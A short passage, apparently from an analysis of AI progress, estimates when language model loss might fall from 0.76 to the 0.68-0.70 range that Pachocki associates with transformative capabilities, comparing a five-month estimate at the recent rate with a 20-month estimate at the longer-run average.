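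Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. At the rate since February 2026, loss would fall from 0.76 to the middle of that range in about five months. If that rate mostly reflects a backlog, the average rate since GPT-4, about 0.043 a year, is a better guide, and the same fall would take 20 months.
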